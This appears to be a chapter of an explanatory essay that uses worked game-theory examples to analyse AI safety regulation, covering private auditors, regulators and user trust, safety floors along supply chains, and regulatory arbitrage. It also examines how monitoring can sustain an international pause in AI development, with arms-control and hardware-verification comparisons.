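The government can pay the auditor a bounty for catching unsafe companies. Or it can pay a fee in every case and take it back if the auditor misses a violation, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2 under either scheme, the auditor's payoffs are as follows:

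| Companies' plan | Bounty, invests | Bounty, idle | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it contains the companies' best plan. If an auditor paid by bounty invests, it deters both companies, catches neither, and loses the 1 it spent. It does better by staying idle, and the companies then develop unsafely. A larger bounty doesn't help, since even a bounty of 100 pays nothing when there is nobody to catch. In the inspection game, too, an inspector rewarded for catches seemed to have little reason to commit to a rate that would end violations, and an investment that companies can see is a commitment of this kind.

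Under the vigilant scheme, the auditor earns 0.2 by investing and nothing by staying idle, so it invests. If idle auditors catch nobody, the fee only has to exceed the cost of investing. The government pays the fee even when no company violates, because the aim is to deter violations. Bounties cost the government nothing in this model, but they have no effect.

In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers, bounties leave nearly all auditors idle. Vigilant payments lead many auditors, but not all, to invest when the risk is in the dilemma zone, where unsafe play would otherwise spread although safety gives developers a higher payoff. If companies have become used to being safe under any auditor, an idle auditor keeps its whole fee of 1.2, while one that invests keeps only 0.2. Auditors then become complacent, and unsafe development returns. Auditors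 also have no reason to invest while companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, because an auditor that misses either of two unsafe companies loses its fee. A fee above about 2.8 would give them a reason, but they would then also invest where the risk is low, which slows development that is worth the risk in the model.

A better auditor can cause the same problem. With detection at 60 per cent, safe play takes hold once the risk of disaster passes roughly 40 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without auditors. That is close to the 33 per cent at which mutual safety starts to give developers a higher payoff. With detection at 90 per cent, safe play would take hold at any level of risk, even zero. As in the earlier race models, this counts as over-regulation only if nobody outside the industry would suffer from a disaster. Bova and colleagues accept more generous payments where outsiders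 would suffer a lot.

The vigilant scheme has a weakness that the numbers hide. Someone has to discover the violations that the auditor missed, and the model assumes that the government always does. Suppose it discovers only a share m of them. An idle auditor then keeps its fee with probability 1 − m, and investing is worthwhile only if

fee × m > cost of investing.

With a fee of 1.2 and a cost of 1, the government must discover more than 83 per cent of missed violations. If it discovers half, the fee must exceed 2. Bova and colleagues say that a regulatory market needs a government that can monitor AI companies itself. The government's task may be easier than the auditor's, because it can wait for complaints or accidents to reveal a violation, though taking back a fee after a catastrophe is much worse than preventing the catastrophe.

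The model also matches companies with auditors, whereas in a real market companies would choose their own. An unsafe company would look for a lax auditor, and auditors might compete by being lenient. Bova and colleagues compare auditors who overlook new risks to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

### Users who decide whether to trust

None of the models so far includes the users of AI systems, although they provide the revenue. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds them as players. A user either trusts an AI system and adopts it, or refuses it. The system's creator either complies with safety rules or violates them. The regulator either enforces the rules or doesn't. With three players and two actions each, the payoff table has eight cells.

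The table uses parameter values from the paper, plus an invented loss for users of unsafe systems. A user gains 4 from a safe system and loses 2 from an unsafe one. The creator earns 4 from a sale, pays 0.5 for safety work, and loses 1.5 if the regulator punishes it. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever the user adopts the system. Enforcement costs it 0.5, and punishing a violator costs another 0.5.

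| User | Creator | Regulator | User's payoff | Creator's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Complies | Idle | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Violates | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Trusts | Violates | Idle | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuses | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Refuses | Complies | Idle | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Refuses | Violates | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
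| Refuses | Violates | Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator earns more by staying idle, whatever the user and the creator choose. If the regulator is idle, the creator saves 0.5 by violating, so the user expects an unsafe product and refuses it. The only equilibrium is the last row, where all three get nothing, although they would all be better off in the first row.

The size of the fine makes no difference, because an idle regulator never imposes it. This result arises because the regulator's funding depends on whether people use AI, not on whether the regulator does its job. If unsafe systems gave users a small benefit instead of a loss, the equilibrium would be the fourth row, where creators sell unsafe systems and users adopt them.

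Alalawi and colleagues consider two alternative remedies. In one, the government rewards a regulator for catching a violator. Suppose the reward is 2, or 1.5 after the cost of punishing, and all users trust the system. Regulators then do better by enforcing if more than a third of creators violate, since at one third the expected net reward, 1.5 × 1/3, equals the enforcement cost of 0.5. Creators do better by complying if more than a third of regulators enforce. This is the inspection game again, with the government's reward in place of the inspector's benefit from catching a violator. In some of the paper's simulations, the rates of violation and enforcement rise and fall in an endless cycle.

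The reward works a little better here than the bounty in *Both Eyes Open* because creators choose without knowing whether their regulator enforces. In that paper, companies can see a private auditor's investment, so it deters all of them and the auditor earns no bounty. If companies couldn't see the investment, a large enough bounty would keep some auditors at work and some companies violating.

When unsafe systems harm users, rewards can also fail to build trust. If nobody trusts AI, nobody adopts it, and the regulator earns no rewards. In the simulations with 100 players of each type, trust never developed under these conditions, whatever the size of the reward.

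The other remedy is for users to check the regulator's record and adopt a system only if the regulator enforces. An idle regulator then loses its funding of 4. If the creator complies, the regulator gets 3.5 by enforcing and nothing by staying idle. The creator gets 3.5 by complying and 2.5 by violating, and the user gets 4 by adopting and 0 by not adopting. Nobody gains by switching, so the first row of the table is now an equilibrium. The fine matters again because it has to exceed the cost of safety work.

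The bad equilibrium becomes easier to leave, though it still exists. Users who trust conditionally lose nothing when regulators are idle, because they don't adopt. They can therefore spread by chance among users who always refuse. Once there are enough conditional users, a regulator that starts to enforce gains their business, and creators under that regulator have reason to comply.

Conditional trust secures compliance only if enforcement costs the regulator less than the funding that trust brings in. When Alalawi and colleagues raise the cost from 0.5 to 5, a regulator with trusting users and compliant creators loses 1 by enforcing, and conditional trust no longer secures compliance. It can even do harm if an unsafe system would still be of some use, because no regulator can afford to approve the system and conditional users go without it. High costs are realistic for the most advanced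 AI systems, since evaluators compete with developers for experts and computing power. The paper recommends public investment in evaluation and subsidies for organizations that do it well.

Users also need to know which regulators do their job. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments register models, so that users can see which evaluation belongs to which system, and that evaluators publish their planned tests in advance. A hospital buying software can study these records, but someone downloading a chatbot probably won't. Users also act in their own interest, so they have no reason to withhold trust from a system that serves them well but endangers other people. This remedy therefore suits faulty products better than catastrophic risks. Some of the same researchers have since had language models play the three roles.

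### Minimum standards along a supply chain

For many AI products, one company trains a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for hospitals, law firms or banks. A regulator has to decide which of them should meet a safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this choice can determine whether the standard helps or harms.

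This game cannot be written as a small payoff table, because each firm's effort can be any amount and the specialist sees the developer's effort before choosing its own. A strategy for the specialist is a rule that gives a response to every possible effort by the developer. The modeller therefore works backwards, first finding the specialist's best response and then the developer's best choice given that response.

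In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it first, the specialist then raises it further, and each pays the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals total safety, and the firms split it equally. Each extra unit of safety therefore brings a firm half a unit of revenue, so each firm adds 0.25, the point at which its marginal cost reaches 0.5. Total safety is 0.5, and each firm earns a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19.

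A regulator can now set a minimum level of safety, or floor. The developer's floor applies to the model it hands over, and the specialist's applies to the finished product. If either firm can't make a profit under the rule, it drops out and neither earns anything from the product. These are the outcomes under several rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
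|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect, in which a safety floor of 0.4 makes the product less safe. Without the rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, for a total of 0.5. With it, the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 from wherever it starts. If the developer has done no safety work, the specialist will add the full 0.4, because it would rather earn 0.04 than nothing. Without the rule, it would have added only 0.25 to such a model. The developer therefore does no safety work, since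 its profit rises from 0.19 to 0.2, which is half of 0.4. This removes 0.25 of safety effort while the specialist adds only 0.15 more than before, so the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

In this example, a safety floor that applies only to the specialist backfires if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by doing nothing than it would save. Above 0.5, the floor forces total safety above its old level, but the developer leaves the specialist just enough profit to stay in business. Above 2, both firms give up.

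In the model, a minimum safety standard backfires if it applies only to companies that build applications and is set just below what firms already do. A cautious regulator might set such a standard to write existing practice into law with a small margin, expecting it to do little good and no harm.

The last row of the table shows how a higher standard can help both firms. They would earn the most together if each added 0.5, but they can't keep a promise to do so. Once the developer has added its 0.5, the specialist earns 0.31 by adding 0.25 and 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5. The developer foresees this and breaks the promise first, because keeping it would earn the developer 0.13, less than the 0.19 it gets with no agreement. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Floors on both firms make the promise binding, and each then earns 0.25 instead of 0.19.

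This benefit has a limit. If the rule makes each firm add an equal amount e, each earns e − e². This is more than they earn without a rule when e is between 0.25 and 0.75, but profits fall to zero when e reaches 1. Within that range, two profit-seeking firms would have reason to ask for regulation. This is one explanation for companies' public calls for rules, although companies can also have less flattering motives, such as burdening smaller rivals.

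Laufer and colleagues extend the model to firms that invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that, with this kind of cost curve, some weak floor backfires in every game where both firms would invest in both performance and safety without a rule. A floor never backfires when it applies only to the general-purpose developer. A floor on the specialist can still backfire when the firms bargain over how to split revenue. If they see a floor of 0.49 on the specialist and then choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, the developer takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, and total safety is still only 0.49.

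The result depends on the specialist being able to make up, at some cost, for whatever safety work the developer leaves out. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article about the research published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer himself notes that an application company can't easily identify weaknesses inherited from the base model. If some weaknesses can't be repaired later, a developer that leaves them in could lose the specialist and its own share of the revenue. The model also has only one developer. If there were several, a specialist left with almost no profit could switch to one that does more safety work, and that threat might keep developers from cutting their effort.

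Nobody has measured the effect in any real industry, and Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law. The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers of general-purpose AI and companies that build applications. In the model, this is the better arrangement only if the minimum standards are high enough for both.

### Who pays and who watches

Although all three models are about enforcing safety rules, they place the cost of enforcement and the knowledge of violations in different hands.

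| | Private auditors | Users, creators and regulators | Developer and specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for enforcement | The government, through bounties or fees | The regulator, out of funding that depends on adoption | Nobody, because enforcement is free |
| Who observes a violation | A good auditor, 60 per cent of the time; the government finds the rest | An enforcing regulator, every time | Violation is impossible; a firm complies or drops out |
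| Assumption that drives the result | Companies see the auditor's quality before they choose | Users know whether the regulator enforces | The specialist can make up for the developer's missing effort |

Each model assumes that an important piece of information is free. The government learns which auditors missed something, users learn which regulators are idle, and the regulator of the supply chain can measure safety exactly. Every remedy above would be weaker if that information had to be paid for. A minimum standard is the most vulnerable, because a floor of 1 on the specialist has little effect if the specialist can add 0.25 and claim to have added 0.5. The standard would then be subject to the deterrence condition like any other rule, and the specialist would not comply if the expected penalty were less than about 0.06.

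Greater transparency does not always improve outcomes in these models, because its effect depends on what each party can do with the information. When companies know their auditor's quality, a bounty leaves auditors idle, but the same knowledge lets a vigilant fee deter many violations, though not all. Users who know the regulator's record keep the regulator honest. The developer can shift work to the specialist because the specialist knows the developer's effort.

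### Moving out of reach

These models leave out a company's option to move its activity elsewhere, though the supply chain model does let firms drop out. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a game in three steps. First, a government regulates conduct within its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule through regulatory arbitrage, moving the regulated activity to a more lenient country while still serving the original customers. Finally, the government decides whether to tolerate the evasion or extend its rules to conduct abroad.

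The authors describe the game in words, but a simple inequality captures the company's choice. Let V be the value of the market, k the cost of complying, m the cost of moving, and x the penalty the company expects if the government pursues it abroad. Complying yields V − k, evading yields V − m − x, and withdrawing yields 0. The company complies if

k ≤ m + x and k ≤ V.

If the market is worth 10, compliance costs 4 and moving costs 1, the company evades unless it expects a penalty of at least 3. If compliance and evasion would each cost 12, it withdraws.

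Companies that sell digital goods can move at little cost because they can supply them from anywhere. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and so avoided liability in the European Union, although Europeans could use the service. An AI developer might likewise train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless think that evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to provide emails held in Europe, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which obliges American companies to hand over data under a warrant even if they store it abroad. Such laws raise x in the inequality. The EU's AI Act can also apply to providers outside the Union.

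In the supply chain model, relocation can undo the benefit of minimum standards. When the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each earns 0.25. If the specialist moves to escape its minimum, it can cut its effort to 0.25 and earn 0.31, so it leaves if moving costs less than about 0.06. The developer, which still has to meet its own minimum, then earns only 0.13. That is less than it would earn without any regulation, so it no longer supports a standard that both firms would otherwise have welcomed.

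Governments may also encourage companies to move. A country with lax rules gains jobs and tax revenue, while people elsewhere bear part of the risk. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and say that companies can shape rules in their favour by sharing the gains from relocation. The threat of falling behind other countries has a similar effect, and the paper says it helped technology companies obtain the veto of a Californian AI safety bill in 2024.

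But if producing several versions is expensive, a company may instead apply the strictest large market's rule everywhere, as Apple did when it put the EU's required charging port on iPhones worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that this will happen with AI regulation as a whole, because governments have too much at stake to accept another country's rules. They expect a fragmented system with occasional cooperation.

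A company that can't comply with a rule may quickly withdraw its product. According to Fast Company Middle East, the US government required Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released a model called Kimi K3 and published its weights, the trained parameters that let others run the model themselves. Such a release may give users in a strictly regulated country an alternative whose developer the regulator can't easily reach.

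## Agreements between states and the incentive to cheat in secret

A government can fine a company that breaks its safety rules, but two states that agree to pause AI development have no authority above them to enforce the agreement. The agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Under the participation condition, each state must do at least as well by joining as by staying out. Under the deterrence condition, each state must do at least as well by complying as by joining and then cheating in secret.

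A pause without inspections is inexpensive and would leave both states better off if both kept to it, but in a prisoner's dilemma each gains by breaking it. Putting inspectors in every data centre might remove the incentive to cheat, but it might also cost more than the pause is worth.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out when some level of monitoring passes both tests. The paper is partly a check on Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres.

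### The payoffs of a pause

Each state in Gan's example values its survival at 1 and sole control of the most advanced AI at a further 4. If both pause or both develop AI, each expects half of that control, worth 2. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A catastrophe would wipe out the value of both survival and control. Its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do.

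| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival never answers (a breakout) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6 in the notation used earlier. A mutual pause gives each state 1.5 more than a race, 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from lower costs. Gan chose these inputs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control.

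### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Suppose the states monitor each other at a rate of m findings per month, so monitoring exposes a secret programme after 1/m months on average. The other state has a response window of w months. If a finding comes within that window, the other state restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2.

The chance of no finding within the window is e^(−mw), so cheating yields an average of

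3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)).

Complying pays at least as much when this is no more than 2.5. That requires e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

With a window of 12 months, the states need 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring at that rate has only a 32 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme within the window.

A fairly low chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating because a cheater has more to lose than to gain. A successful breakout adds 0.7 to the 2.5 from a mutual pause, while exposure subtracts 1.5. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The calculation is the same as for a company that loses its illegal gain and also pays a fine, except that the collapse of the pause replaces the fine.

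A state that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, the states would need 0.19 findings per month, six times as many. The lower rate is adequate only if each government trusts that the other's payoffs match those in the table. If one valued a breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, the chance of exposure would have to be 50 per cent to deter it.

### What the states will pay, and for how long

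In the example, monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27 × m. At the start of the pause the reduction is 0.86, which leaves each state with 1.64, still more than the 1 it would get from a race. Before monitoring is subtracted, a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so the most monitoring either state will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Even at that rate, a breakout at the start would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

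The deterrence condition requires m to be at least 0.383/w, and the participation condition requires it to be at most 0.056. These limits are equal at a critical window of w = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, no level of monitoring satisfies both conditions.

The window depends on how fast the follower could catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, a lag of six months and a catch-up time of about 12. Catching up takes longer than the lag because much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, but diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If G is the gap, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share that diffusion closes each month, catching up takes

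(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

when a and δ are constant. In the full model, a rises over time. Computing power doubles every six months even while both states keep to the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs | Better than a race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
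| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement can hold only until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Two years into the pause, both states would rather race than pay for monitoring, even though monitoring could still deter a breakout. Nothing visible has changed by then, because the leader is exactly as far ahead as on the first day.

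That date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8. The game stops applying then, because the leader would end the planned 36-month pause on schedule before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.79 months and the agreement can't start. The agreement can hold only until month 10.9 if a state needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

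Raising the value of control makes cheating more tempting, but it also makes the states willing to pay more for monitoring, which limits its effect on the date. In Gan's formulas, doubling the value from 4 to 8 brings the date forward to about month 11, but doubling it again delays it to about month 17.

Gan treats the breakout as a success once the follower passes the frozen leader. But in the simulation behind the example, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. So the payoff of 3.2 is right only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it immediately.

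Similar rivals have less time to react to cheating. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either state would pay for. If the states are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and the agreement's prospects depend on how long a lead must be to be decisive. No agreement can start if six months is enough, but one can hold until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months. By contrast, in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, which had no secret cheating, equal rivals could sustain a mutual pause even when the harm from a catastrophe was too small for unequal rivals to do so.

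### Racing is still an equilibrium

Passing both tests makes mutual compliance an equilibrium, but the other equilibrium remains. Suppose the states pay for monitoring that produces 0.05 findings per month, and the window is 12 months. The payoffs below leave out the cost of monitoring, which is the same in every cell.

| | B pauses | B advances in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.78, 2.21 |
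| **A advances in secret** | 2.21, 0.78 | 1, 1 |

Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A should comply if it thinks B is at least 43 per cent likely to comply. After a year, when the window has shrunk to 8.61 months, A must think B is at least 79 per cent likely to comply under the same monitoring.

At the minimum monitoring rate that passes Gan's test, a state is indifferent between complying and cheating even when it is certain that its rival complies. Any doubt about the rival's compliance is then a reason to cheat, so this rate would be a poor choice for two governments that distrust each other.

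### Whether the threat to restart is credible

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the state that discovers it will respond. In Gan's example it will, because restarting gives it a payoff of 1 and waiting gives it 0.6. Both the threat to respond and the value of the agreement depend on how dangerous a race would be. The next table varies the chance of catastrophe when both states race and keeps Gan's other numbers.

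| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Payoff of a race | Critical window (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 17.3 | Never |
| 30% | 1.3 | 10.3 | About 6 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 4.9 | About 28 |
| 60% | 0.4 | None | Never |

If a race is fairly safe, the benefit of avoiding it is too small to justify the monitoring. Greater danger makes an agreement easier to sustain until the chance of catastrophe passes 53 per cent. Above that point, racing has a lower payoff than waiting, and the game becomes chicken. A state that discovered a breakout would let it continue, and because the cheater knows this, no amount of monitoring deters cheating.

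Gan finds both problems after replacing the invented risks with those from the simulation. If a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat to restart isn't credible for the first 6.1 months. By then, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. In a milder version, where that chance is 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement can hold only until month 0.1.

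What to do about a violation is an old problem in arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines it through four cases of noncompliance (the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea). Its guiding question comes from the strategist Fred Iklé: "After detection – what?"

Besides restarting its own programme, a state could attack the cheater's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposed deterrence regime called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage, hack or even bomb a rival's project. If such an attack reduced an exposed cheater's payoff from 1 to 0.5, Gan's critical window would fall to 5.4 months and the agreement could hold until about month 26. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state might fire missiles at a data centre because it was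 mistaken about what was happening inside. They also expect this kind of deterrence to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms would eventually let a state do advanced work without large data centres that a rival could attack.

### False alarms and late discoveries

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the deterrence condition to a state under an arms-control treaty. With Gan's numbers, the state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below 68 per cent, as before.

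Avenhaus also allows for false alarms, whereas every finding in Gan's game is true. If false alarms lower payoffs, the state violates the agreement with some probability, as in the inspection game between a developer and a regulator, unless the inspector commits to a procedure in advance. Gan's states make this kind of commitment because they pay for the monitoring before either decides whether to cheat.

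Even with that commitment, false alarms would shorten the agreement. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a false finding restarts the race between two compliant states, the average payoff from complying falls from 2.5 to 2.35. If the payoff from cheating is unchanged, the critical window rises to 9.8 months and the agreement can hold only until about month 8.

The timing of inspections matters as well as their accuracy, and *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) treats timeliness as a basic concept alongside the probability of detection. In one of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation, and a violator's gain grows with the time until discovery, up to d for a full year. With no other inspections, the penalty b must be at least d to deter violations. Adding a mid-year inspection that never misses a violation limits the time until discovery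 to six months, so b only has to be half of d. If the extra inspection misses half of all violations, the best time for it is a third of the way through the year, and b has to be two-thirds of d.

In Avenhaus's model the violator gains a little more each month, whereas in Gan's it gains everything once the window closes. A fixed inspection schedule can therefore stop working during a pause. In Gan's example, a secret advance starts in month 12 and is discovered ten months later. A ten-month delay would have been short enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 the follower needs only 8.61 months to overtake.

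An inspection agency must also decide how to divide its effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that the best division depends on whether the returns to extra resources rise or fall. Suppose an agency has two teams and two states to inspect. If one team has a 20 per cent chance of finding a violation and two teams together have a 60 per cent chance, the agency should send both to one state chosen at random, because each state then faces a 30 per cent chance of detection. If one team has a 40 per cent chance and two have a 60 per cent chance, it should send one to each state. Gan's formula has falling returns, which favours an even split, but a search for hidden data centres might find nothing until the agency has committed substantial resources to it.

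### Monitoring that reveals too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, but in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the threat that transparency poses to a state's security. Access that proves a state's compliance can also show its rival where it is weak. A deal with enough transparency to reassure one side may shift the balance of power so far that this side breaks the deal to exploit what it has learned. A deal with less transparency may not reassure that side enough. If no level of access avoids both problems, no deal is possible.

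This cost could affect either of Gan's conditions. At the start of the pause, the agreement holds unless the cost per unit of monitoring exceeds 47. Resources account for 27 of that, so neither state would join if inspections also exposed secrets worth more than 20. The exposed secrets could also make a breakout more attractive to the state that learns them. If they raised the payoff of a breakout from 3.2 to 3.6, the agreement could hold only until about month 7.

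Better technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make compliance easier to check, but that the information they collect can also give the monitoring state a military advantage. Halving the cost of monitoring extends Gan's agreement by about a year only if the cheaper method doesn't reveal more secrets.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also questions the comparison with nuclear treaties. Some of those treaties rest partly on accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race for a lasting monopoly on AI may offer no such basis for restraint. Gan's example also involves parity, since each state expects half of the control in a race. If the leader expected 60 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement could hold only until month 2.9.

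Some rivals nevertheless accept inspections. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. In Gan's model, by contrast, the payoffs are fixed and both states know them.

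### Treaties that enforce themselves

The same two tests apply to environmental treaties, which have many more members. As Gan recounts, Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) argues that these treaties work when they are self-enforcing, meaning that their terms make it in each country's interest both to join and to comply. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, has nearly every country as a member, whereas a pause between two AI powers would need far fewer governments to agree. But late discovery of a violation does less damage under the Montreal Protocol, because a country that secretly produces a banned chemical doesn't overtake its rivals within months.

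Barrett's argument is a reason to look for terms that make compliance more valuable. Gan considers a term that requires the follower to match the leader's safety research for as long as both comply. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. If the same cut applies in the game, the chance of catastrophe during a mutual pause falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent and the payoff of complying rises from 2.5 to 2.6. That small gain makes cheating less tempting and raises what each state will pay for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Checking the safety research would use up some of the gain, but the agreement would still last longer than before unless monitoring costs rose by more than 27 per cent.

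Gan's game covers a single review period, and neither state looks ahead to the next. If the states expected to renew the agreement many times, a cheater would also lose the benefits of future cooperation, which would make compliance easier to sustain. This effect would be weaker if both states knew that growing computing power was about to end the agreement.

### Verification built into the chips

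Several of these problems would shrink if a state could prove what its AI chips were doing without revealing anything else to inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe a proposal to give each AI chip a secure processor that could produce verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour and block computations that break agreed rules.

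Their argument for why such agreements could be stable is about the lead that a cheater can build. In their model, mutual compliance is worth 1, winning the race is worth V, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If q is the chance of catastrophe in a race and p is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win, complying pays more when

V × (1 − q) × p < 1.

With V at 1.5 and q at 10 per cent, a state complies unless it thinks its chance of winning, p, is at least 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think that hardware could reveal a violation fast enough to keep p close to 50 per cent, since the other side would join the race almost at once. If V is 2, however, the threshold drops to 56 per cent, and even a small head start would tempt a state to cheat.

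Aarne and Petrie also claim that no chance of winning would tempt a state to defect once the risk q exceeds 1/V, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/V. When V is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent, not 67, so they understate the stability of the agreement. When V is 3, it is 67 per cent, not 33, so they overstate it. They acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic and makes defection look less tempting than it is. If losing were worth 0.3, the chance of winning needed to make defection worthwhile would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

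Chips that block forbidden computations may make an agreement less stable than chips that only report them. A state that secretly finds a way around the blocking can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked, whereas with reporting alone, a state that learns of a violation can start racing immediately. But if an agreement that relied only on reporting collapsed, both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which could set off a very fast race.

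Aarne and Petrie, like Gan, treat joining as a separate decision. They suggest that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might still join under plausible values. But if the value of winning, V, is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe, q, is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 to that state, and it would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the weaker state offered a concession worth more than 0.08. The weaker state could offer that and still be better off than in a race, which is worth only 0.27 to it.

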